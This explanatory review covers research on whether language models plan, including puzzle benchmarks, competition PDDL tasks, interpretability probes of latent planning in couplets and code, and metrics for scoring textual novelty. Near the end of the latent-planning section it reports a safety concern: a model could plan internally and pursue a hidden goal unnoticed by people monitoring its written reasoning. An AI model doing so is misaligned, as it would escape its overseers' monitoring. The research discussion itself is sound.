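The first criticism is correct. Shojaee and colleagues later limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs, though they mention only a change in the puzzle's dynamics and don't say that the larger puzzles were impossible. They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

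However, output length doesn't explain the main Tower of Hanoi result. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that the models stop early. But stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

The program test is also weak evidence of planning. Lawsen ran too few trials to support firm statistical conclusions, and the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard programming exercise. A model could reproduce it from memory, which would fit the retrieval argument.

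In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) re-ran both puzzles with another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. This removed the problem of long answers, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, as they had trouble from four disks onwards and often made legal moves back and forth without making progress.

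The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved examples with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size in the three-pair puzzles that the models tested by Apple had failed. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat.

That pattern makes sense given what the puzzles require. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is across. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but the solver only has to find the routine once. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three has very few valid solutions, and the solver has to search for one.

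Re-testing therefore confirmed the Tower of Hanoi failure at around eight disks, but the River Crossing result did not hold up as a general claim about reasoning models. The Tower of Hanoi result is also doubtful evidence about planning, because the models Apple tested did no better when the prompt included the algorithm and they only had to follow it. At least part of their trouble was carrying out a long, known procedure accurately, which is a different skill from finding a plan.

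### New tasks and competition-winning planners

The strongest evidence against the claim that language models can't plan comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they retitled and extended in 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs, and generated 45 new tasks for each. The validator VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, whatever its length.

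These tasks are much harder than those in PlanBench. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some of the known plans exceed 1,000 steps.

Each model received the domain and the task in PDDL, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The comparison planners were LAMA, a popular baseline, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

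Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's 2026 model, solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu solved 234, DecStar 227 and LAMA 204. Gemini 3 Pro solved 233 and GPT-5 solved 205. Progress had been fast. Among OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced the names of all actions, objects and properties with random strings. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. The last column shows whether Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the original domain in its written reasoning.

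| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile (painting floor patterns) | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
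| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (coordinating planetary rovers) | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner (collecting and using tools) | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 | No |
| **Total out of 360** | **234** | **205** | **152** | **245** | **231** | |

The claim "outperforms the planners" needs some qualification, even if the gap of 11 tasks is more than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, and well behind in Rovers and Miconic. A different mix of domains could have reversed the order. Between them, the three planners solved at least 253 tasks, the sum of the best planner result in each domain. The planners also worked under a fixed time limit on one processor core, while the models ran on large clusters of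 specialised chips.

Even so, a language model that finds valid plans for 245 demanding new tasks can plan, if planning means finding a sequence of actions that works.

### What the renamed tasks show

After the renaming, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 about 40% fewer (93, down from 157), so the original names were still helping these models a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer, though it often wrote considerably more reasoning to solve them. GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed tasks.

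Gemini could have solved problems in some of the renamed domains by recognising them and drawing on strategies from its training data. Renaming leaves a domain's structure intact, so a grid in which something pushes other things onto target squares still looks like Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it frequently identified Sokoban, Blocksworld, Floortile and Transport, but never the other four domains.

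The totals from the table don't fit the idea that recognition explained Gemini's high score. If it did, Gemini should have kept its results in the recognised domains and lost them elsewhere. Instead, it lost seven solved tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the four recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the other four.

This even split is less conclusive than it looks, because renaming seems to hurt more in the four domains that Gemini recognised (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport). GPT-5 fell from 73 to 43 in those four and from 132 to 109 in the others. The contrast is even bigger for DeepSeek-R1, which fell from 50 to 12 in the four and from 107 to 81 in the others. Gemini may have avoided large losses in the four domains partly because it recognised them.

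The other four domains are therefore better evidence. Gemini kept 134 of its 141 solved tasks there without ever naming the domain in its reasoning. A model can use a familiar pattern without naming it, so training data may still have helped. But because the tasks were new and the familiar words had been removed, the result rules out the simplest version of the retrieval argument, in which the model uses those words to find a stored plan. Some of the models' valid plans also ran to hundreds of steps.

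In a weaker version, the model may still retrieve a general strategy and apply it to the new case. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal, a well-known method that works on any Blocksworld problem. It's not obvious that this should count against the model, because a person who used the same method would also have learned it somewhere and would still have to work out which block to move next.

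### Sliding tiles and straight corridors

Two other studies, published within a few months of these results, found failures on puzzles that are tiny by comparison.

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. No starting position needs more than 31 moves. GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and the small Llama 3.1 8B attempted 50 puzzles without being allowed to run code. GPT-5-Thinking had the best result, solving 30% when the prompt demonstrated a search method, but it solved only 8% when the prompt gave just the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle across all the prompting styles.

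GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68% when it got extra attempts, resuming from its last valid position with a note on its mistake and the length of the shortest solution. The puzzles it solved took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens.

In a final experiment, the models chose one move at a time from a list of all valid moves, and none reached a solution. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, although the prompt included the previous move and an instruction not to repeat moves. Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to keep track of the board. It is certainly evidence that the models don't reliably pick a good next move. But each request started afresh, so a model that had found a route at one move could not carry it over to the next. GPT-5-Thinking did better when it had to write the whole solution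 at once, which suggests that the harness, the software that supplied the prompts and the board, was part of the problem.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a very simple version of Sokoban. The map is a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player solves it by moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal. The models' performance consistently got worse once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. The paper lists GPT-5 in its description of the setup, but reports results for GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss 120B.

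Monti and colleagues mostly explain this as a problem of counting, though at one point they describe it as a fundamental constraint on planning ahead. The model has to read a row of characters, work out how many squares there are, and write exactly that many moves. If it makes a mistake at each square with probability *p*, its chance of getting through ℓ squares without a mistake is (1 − *p*)^ℓ. With *p* at 2%, that is about 60% for 25 squares and 13% for 100.

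A second experiment supports the counting explanation. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and a classical planner then found the solution. Accuracy improved only modestly, because the descriptions were nearly always valid PDDL but often gave the wrong corridor length. The model also did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones, although rotating a corridor doesn't change the plan in any important way. These failures remained even though the classical planner did all the planning, so they can't be planning failures.

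Neither study tested Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so neither contradicts the best results from the competition domains. But the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference in results. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 of the 360 competition tasks but almost none of the sliding-tile puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 solved ten full Sokoban tasks in PDDL, where every square has its own name and the model doesn't need to count characters.

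The kind of search involved is the most likely explanation for the sliding-tile results. In Spanner or Childsnack, a model can find a routine and repeat it. In the 8-puzzle, moving one tile into place often pushes another one out, so the solver has to compare alternatives and remember which it has already tried. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* includes a test condition that gives the model files for recording the positions it has visited, the dead ends, and the options it has yet to explore. If a model did much better with the files, its difficulty would have been more with keeping track of the search than with choosing actions.

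The two studies do show that skill at one kind of planning problem doesn't reliably predict skill at another. A model that succeeds on 245 competition tasks may still fail to solve a nine-square puzzle.

### Cost, guarantees and optimality

Kambhampati and his colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to the 2026 results. Several of their 2024 objections still apply. These are reasons to prefer another tool, but they don't show that language models can't plan.

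In Valmeekam and colleagues' tests, o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, while GPT-4 cost $1.80. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. In a newer study, Corrêa and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, while their planners used 8 GiB and typically finished within seconds. A company that already has its problem in PDDL would have little reason to pay for a language model. It would have more reason to if the problem came as an email or a conversation and nobody had written the formal description.

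**Soundness and completeness.** A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Language models guarantee neither. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved. A classical planner that runs out of time returns no plan, but a language model may return an invalid one that looks right. For formal problems, an easy remedy is to run a validator and discard the plans that fail. The Arizona group has long recommended doing this in a loop, with the model proposing plans until one passes. This works only where someone has written the rules precisely enough for a program to check plans against them.

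Language models can't guarantee that their plans are valid, but neither can people planning a house move or a project, and nobody concludes that those people are unable to plan. The lack of a guarantee still matters a great deal when deciding where to rely on a model without checking its work.

**Optimality.** Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans. Suppose a Blocksworld task is to swap the top two blocks of a ten-block tower. The shortest plan takes eight actions. Gemini's usual method, which is to put all the blocks on the table and rebuild the tower, takes 36, but either plan counts as solving the task.

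## Can planning be measured inside a model?

A writer can produce a rhyming couplet by choosing the final rhyme first and writing a line that leads to it, or by starting the line and looking for a rhyme near the end. The finished couplet doesn't show which method the writer used. Text from a language model doesn't show this either, so some researchers define planning by mechanism and look inside the model for latent planning, meaning planning that the model doesn't write out. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found good evidence of it over short stretches of text, from a couple of words to a line of verse. Their results conflict on which models do it, partly because they use different definitions and tools.

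### Features, probes and interventions

A language model writes one token at a time. For every token in the text so far, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and updates them in a series of layers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "rabbit" or the end of a line of poetry. The second network is called a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, depending on which part of the computation it reproduces.

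A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's activations, such as a word the model will write later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not be using it.

Researchers test whether the model uses the information by intervening on its activations while it runs and observing the output. They can suppress a feature, add a pattern of activations (steering), or copy in activations from a run on a different text (patching). If the output changes as predicted, the activations they altered probably help determine the output.

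### The rabbit couplet

The best-known result comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The team expected the model to improvise, combining cues about sound and meaning at the last word. They traced the computation with a 30-million-feature transcoder and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

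The team then suppressed the "rabbit" features in Haiku itself at the line break, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The ending changed, and so did the words leading up to it, which no longer made a comparison. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like".

The team also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

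The injections show that Haiku can write towards a word that someone else has chosen, but not how often it chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features. Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as existence proofs, and estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the plan?* that other researchers can't reproduce the result, because the model is proprietary and the method is complex.

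### Why reading a future word is not enough

Hanna and Ameisen argue that a probe's ability to predict a later word is not enough to show that a model is planning. Their example is a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily learn to predict, when the model has reached 4, that it will soon write 10. But the model only has to add two each time, so it needs no plan.

Even a representation that causes a later word may not be a plan. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already have a feature for "Austin" active, and removing that feature may stop the model from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would have written the word in between, "is", with or without the feature.

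Hanna and Ameisen also tested this on real models. They asked the models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some models, a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. They then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually kept the original one. The sentences didn't prepare for a particular animal either. One had "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals. A plan spread over several tokens could have survived the replacement, so the test doesn't completely rule out planning, but it does show that a successful probe is poor evidence for it.

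### Two formal definitions

Hanna and Ameisen and *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* both build on the rabbit couplet, and both require evidence of causation. Their conditions differ in detail:

| | *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the conditions | Future-token encoding and precursor influence | Forward planning and backward planning |
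| What the model must represent | A feature active early on must have the later token among the tokens it most strongly promotes | The model must have an internal representation of the later token or concept |
| Effect on the later token | Suppressing the feature must remove the token from the output | The representation must cause the model to write the token, at least two tokens ahead |
| Effect on the words before it | Suppressing the feature must change the next token and at least one more before the later token | The representation must cause the model to write a context in which the later token fits |

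The biggest difference is in the last row. Precursor influence only requires the earlier words to change. This is fairly easy to satisfy, since a change early in a text usually affects much of what follows. Backward planning requires the earlier words to suit the planned word, which is closer to what people mean by planning but harder to test.

Precursor influence is stricter in one respect. Read literally, it excludes a model that writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant", since there is no token between them that could change. This exclusion is probably unintended, because the paper describes its criteria as working at any distance.

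### "An accountant", step by step

Hanna and Ameisen's central example is the choice between "a" and "an" before "accountant". They tested it on five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers set in training). A typical prompt ends with "Someone who handles financial records is".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the computation runs roughly as follows:

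1. The description activates features that represent "accountant".
2. Those features activate others that promote writing "accountant".
3. These in turn activate features that promote "an".
4. The model writes "an", and "accountant" can follow.

To check this, the researchers set the planning features to zero in cases where a model had answered correctly. The probability of "an" fell, but the probability of "a" hardly changed when "a" was correct. This makes sense because "a" is far more common in English, so a model can write it by default. The researchers then boosted the features to five times their usual strength in cases where a model had failed. This made "an" much more likely, while boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

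The "accountant" features promote "an" mostly through other features, as the four steps describe. Hanna and Ameisen tested the simpler explanation, that they promote "an" directly, by changing the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effects were much weaker than when the other features could change.

Another possibility is that the model stores "an accountant" as a single unit, like one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task, in which some dogs leave and the model must complete "Now there", choosing "is" or "are" before it gives the number. The results were similar, and it's much less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog" as a unit. This is a good answer, but both tasks test for planning only about two tokens ahead.

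Performance improved with model size. The largest of the five models chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always wrote "a", and the other two were in between. The smaller models could often produce the answer that should have guided their choice. In the dog task, they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

The same approach worked poorly in Spanish, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. The researchers found few planning features there, and changing them had little effect.

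### Gemma: improvised verse, partly planned code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found that Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, improvised its reply to the same carrot line. The reply, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", rhymes as well as Haiku's line, but no group of features met both conditions for planning. The features that promoted "habit" influenced the output only at the last word. Other features responded to sounds such as "et" or to the idea of compulsion, as in "had to grab". The paper's working hypothesis is that these cues combined at the end to select the rhyme, as Lindsey and colleagues had expected of Haiku.

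The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second value, which in Python requires the instruction `key=lambda x: x[1]`. (Python counts from zero, so 1 means the second value.) When the model was about to write the comma before this instruction, a feature for "1" was already active. After the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, the "1" never appeared, and the program failed its test.

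The paper examined 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. It classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 without either label. Some cases were ambiguous because the later token already appeared in the prompt, or because suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense.

An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. This is some evidence that the labels reflect a real difference between tasks, though the numbers are small. In one of the planned tasks, the earlier version had features for two competing continuations, one of which led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the features for that continuation made the model write the correct program.

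### Qwen-3 changes its rhyme but not its route

Hanna and Ameisen also tested Qwen-3 on 985 opening lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. In most cases, it showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active, and attention heads then carried over the rhyming sound from the end of the first line.

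The researchers next suppressed the features for the original rhyming sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. Many of the words before the rhyme also changed.

To test whether the changed words suited the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered lines. They then had the model fill it in while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines, so the altered wording didn't help. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the model did no strong backward planning. If they had measured only whether the earlier words changed, the evidence for planning would have looked much stronger.

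Features that might support planning over a short phrase appeared in a minority of couplets. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Activating such features in ordinary stories led the 14-billion-parameter model to write a coherent sentence that led up to and included the feature's word in only about 10% of cases.

### A simpler tool and a different result

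Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and found evidence of planning in all of them.

Their method needs no transcoder. To steer a couplet from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they average the model's activations at the end of many lines of each kind and compute

*s* = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines).

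They added *s* to the activations at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. In most models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

The researchers tested backward planning by checking whether a line's own words lead to its rhyme. One model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". They removed the first line and the word "trick", then asked the model to finish the line. All 23 models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to their new rhymes at similar rates. In a separate test with questions, steering a model towards a different answer also changed its choice between "a" and "an" before the answer.

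The two teams' couplet results conflict, perhaps because they tested backward planning differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model filled in the last word. The steering may have been strong enough to produce the new rhyme after any wording, which would hide any effect of the wording itself. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so only the remaining words could influence the model's choice of last word.

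However, a shared topic could look like a plan in their test. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and a second line on that subject may well end in "light" even if the model never chose a rhyme in advance. The steering pattern comes from such lines, so it may carry their topics as well as their rhymes. The test also doesn't show how early the model settled on the rhyme, because most of the effect could come from the last two or three words before it.

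### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked which token holds the information about the coming rhyme and whether the model uses it there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

They began with probes, which in the largest model of each family could predict the rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. In ordinary prose, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The models therefore seem to gather information about the rhyme specifically when they write couplets.

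Ma and Rui then used patching to see whether this information mattered. For example, they took a line ending in "doom" and replaced the activations at one token with those from the same line ending in "dread". A success was a second line that rhymed with "dread", such as "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed". The table gives the success rates when they replaced the activations in every layer:

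| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. None of the other 13 models exceeded 7% there, even those whose rhymes a probe could predict from that position. This confirms Hanna and Ameisen's warning about probes.

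In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the effect Ma and Rui got by replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B and the smaller Gemma-2-9B. The agreement between methods makes this finding more credible, though Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for patching.

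The other models may still plan despite their low scores at the line break, since they could store a plan elsewhere, including at the last word of the first line. The high scores at that word don't show planning, because changing "doom" to "dread" changes the word that the second line has to rhyme with. That would redirect the rhyme whether a model plans ahead or looks back only when it needs a rhyme. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme, so even their positive result for Gemma-3-27B doesn't establish backward planning or precursor influence.

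### Commitment is not search

All of these studies look for a model that chooses a later word and writes towards it. Planning in Blocksworld also involves finding a sequence of actions that works, and often comparing alternatives and rejecting some. The closest these experiments come to alternatives is that Haiku had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", active at once, but they don't show the model working out where each would lead. The mention of a carrot and the need for a rhyme with "grab it" could activate "rabbit" by simple association.

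A model could also solve a planning problem without meeting either definition. Suppose it follows a rule that gives a good next action in every situation. All its plans would work, even if no later action influenced an earlier one.

The findings also depend on the tools. In the dog task, Hanna and Ameisen found more features for small numbers than for large ones, and couldn't tell whether the model lacked the others or the transcoder had missed them. The Gemma search could have missed a plan for more reasons. Testing every feature at every token of a 100-token text would take about 42 million checks, so the researchers tested only features that helped to explain the model's next token. They also used features from only one part of each layer, found by autoencoders trained on the earlier version of the model. "Gemma improvised" is therefore best read as "this search found no plan", especially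 since Maar and colleagues reported evidence of planning in models half its size.

Positive results can mislead too. Boosting a feature to five or seven times its normal strength may put the model in a state it would never reach on its own. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the information at Gemma-3-27B's line break might affect the output only when someone inserts it. Suppressing a feature that was already active, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit", gives better evidence of what the model normally does.

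### What this adds to the dispute about written plans

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system that takes the same amount of time to produce every token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues note that this argument also applies to latent planning, but reply that models could still do a simpler kind of planning, much as people plan ahead when they speak. The experiments support this reply. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't prevent it from preparing for later ones.

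These studies reveal much less about whether a model can find a hundred-step plan. None of them tested formal planning problems or the models that did best on those problems. Those models also reason in writing, so much of their planning may be explicit. Hanna and Ameisen turned this kind of reasoning off where Qwen-3 would otherwise have used it. Whether a model plans ahead internally for a couplet or for "an accountant" therefore doesn't affect whether its written plan is valid.

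The same methods could be more useful if researchers applied them to written plans. In the block problem that requires A on B and B on C, they could look for a representation of "B on C" while the model is choosing its first action. If suppressing that representation changed the action, the model's first step would depend on a later part of the plan. Even then, the model might have learned its overall strategy from training data.

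Hanna and Ameisen are more concerned with safety. A model that could plan extensively without writing anything down might pursue a hidden goal, and people monitoring its written reasoning wouldn't notice. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning of this kind in Qwen-3, but they recommend continued monitoring because the ability grew with model size.

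## How is the novelty of a text scored?

No set of rules determines whether a text is new, so a program can't check novelty the way it can check a plan against the rules of a problem. An evaluator has to choose what to compare the text with and how to measure the difference. Some metrics compare wording, some compare meaning, and one recent method compares features of a story such as plot and setting. Researchers who checked these metrics against the judgments of human readers found anything from modest agreement to almost none.

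### New compared with what?

Whether a text counts as new depends on the reference set, the texts it is compared with. Suppose a model writes a story about a lighthouse keeper who turns out to be a ghost. The story may share no sentence with the model's training data, and the model may never have used the plot before, but many human authors have.

| Reference set | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
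|---|---|---|
| The training data | Did the model repeat something it learned from? | Companies rarely publish the training data of commercial models |
| The web | Does the text resemble publicly available writing? | Much writing isn't online, and the text itself may be |
| The model's other outputs | Does the model vary its answers? | Varied answers can all be clichés |
| Other models' outputs | Does the text differ from what models usually write? | A plot that is rare among models may be common among people |
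| The author's own past | Is the idea new to this author? | It is unclear what counts as a model's past |
| All human work | Has anyone done this before? | No complete record exists |

The philosopher Margaret Boden drew a related distinction in her book *The Creative Mind*. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A student who works out a known proof without help is creative only in the psychological sense.

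Historical creativity means the same thing for a model as for a person, although evaluators have to use the web as a stand-in for all human work. Psychological creativity is harder to apply to a model. A person's past includes everything they have read and thought, but a language model usually keeps no memory of earlier conversations. An evaluator could treat either the training data or the model's earlier outputs as its past, and the same text can be new relative to one but not the other.

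He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?*, compare a model's outputs with each other. For problems with checkable answers, they collect several answers from the model, discard the wrong ones, group those with very similar meanings, and count the groups. A model that solves a programming problem in three clearly different ways gets an originality score of 3, even if all three solutions are in textbooks.

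### Why most theories of creativity also require appropriateness

Researchers often use novelty metrics to measure creativity, but most theories of creativity require more than novelty. The standard definition in psychology, which Runco and Jaeger set out in 2012, is that a creative product is both original and effective. Boden's definition requires an idea to be new, surprising and valuable.

If a text didn't also have to be appropriate, random words would count as highly creative. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Heinen and Johnson in which people responded to a noun with a verb. Random verbs scored highest for novelty and lowest for appropriateness, while common verbs showed the opposite pattern. The creative answers fell in between.

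*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) requires an appropriate expression to make sense on its own and to fit its context. One of the paper's examples, "he tended at cloud finger", doesn't make sense on its own. An unexplained mention of sacrifice at the end of a passage might make sense as a phrase but not fit the passage.

He and colleagues score usefulness, originality and surprise, and average the three scores. On factual questions, GPT-4o got 89.0 for usefulness (here, correctness), 9.6 for originality and 8.8 for surprise, for a creativity score of 35.8. Most of that score comes from correctness. They also measure surprise on these questions oddly, as 1 minus the model's stated confidence in its correct answers. A model that doubts its correct answers therefore scores higher on surprise than one that is sure of them.

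An evaluator can also measure novelty alone and test quality separately. This is reasonable as long as nobody reports the novelty score as a measure of creativity.

### Counting new sequences of words

The simplest metric is n-gram novelty. For sequences of *n* words and a reference set *C*, the formula is:

novelty*ₙ*(*x*) = (number of *n*-grams in text *x* that are absent from *C*) / (number of *n*-grams in *x*)

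The result depends heavily on *n*, because almost every individual word in an English text occurs somewhere in a large reference set, while most twelve-word sequences do not.

Saakyan and colleagues avoid choosing one length. For each word, they find the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the model's training data, and calculate how often that run continued with this word. They combine the resulting probabilities *P*₁ to *P*_N into a single number called perplexity:

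perplexity = (*P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*_N)^(−1/N)

A three-word expression whose words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a perplexity of about 4.6. Higher perplexity means the wording is less predictable from the training data.

The Creativity Index, which Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, measures how much of a text someone could assemble from existing snippets. For a minimum length *L*, the uniqueness of a text is the share of its words that do not belong to any matching sequence of *L* or more words. The index adds up the uniqueness at several lengths:

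Creativity Index(*x*) = Σ uniq(*x*, *L*), for *L* = 5 to 12

Lu and colleagues chose this range because uniqueness was close to 0 for most texts at lengths up to five and close to 1 at lengths of twelve or more. The maximum score is 8.

Take the ten-word sentence "At the end of the day walruses prefer unsalted accordions". Suppose its longest match in the reference set is the six-word span "at the end of the day", and nothing outside this span matches.

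| Minimum length *L* | Words inside a match | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 6 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0 of 10 | 1.0 |

The sum for lengths 5 to 7 is 1.8 out of 3.0. Lu and colleagues used this range only for a comparison with GPT-4. On the standard range of 5 to 12, the sentence gets another 1.0 for each length from 8 to 12, for a total of 6.8 out of 8.

Shuffling the words of the original sentence gives "Accordions the of prefer day unsalted end walruses at the". If no sequence of five or more words matches, this string gets the maximum on either range, 3.0 or 8, and so scores as more creative than the original sentence even though it is nonsense.

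The index counts words, whereas ordinary n-gram novelty counts sequences. The walrus sentence contains six five-word sequences, two of which lie inside the matching span, so its five-gram novelty is 67%. Its uniqueness at length 5 is only 40%, because six of its ten words lie inside that span.

Lu and colleagues also have a version that accepts close paraphrases as matches. It pairs each meaningful word in one sequence with the most similar word in the other and averages the distances, then repeats this in the other direction and keeps the larger average. This catches some rewording but ignores word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so the distance between them is zero.

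### What the Creativity Index found

Lu and colleagues compared human novels, poems and speeches with texts that five models wrote from the same opening lines. The models included GPT-3, an early ChatGPT and LLaMA 2, all now old. The reference set was about 900 million web documents. When only exact matches counted, the human texts' average index was higher than the models' by 52.2% for novels, 31.1% for poems and 115.3% for speeches. When paraphrases also counted, the gap for novels widened to 102.5%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold or original hardly changed its index.

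The index was also 30.1% lower for models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains them toward answers people prefer. The drop was only 8.9% when paraphrases counted as matches, so this training seems to have affected wording more than content.

A published poem would match itself perfectly if it were in the reference set, so Lu and colleagues removed web pages that copied, quoted or cited the human poems and speeches. The filtering may also have removed some ordinary matches and raised the human scores a little. The result for novels is more reliable because those books came out after the web collection ended and needed no such filtering.

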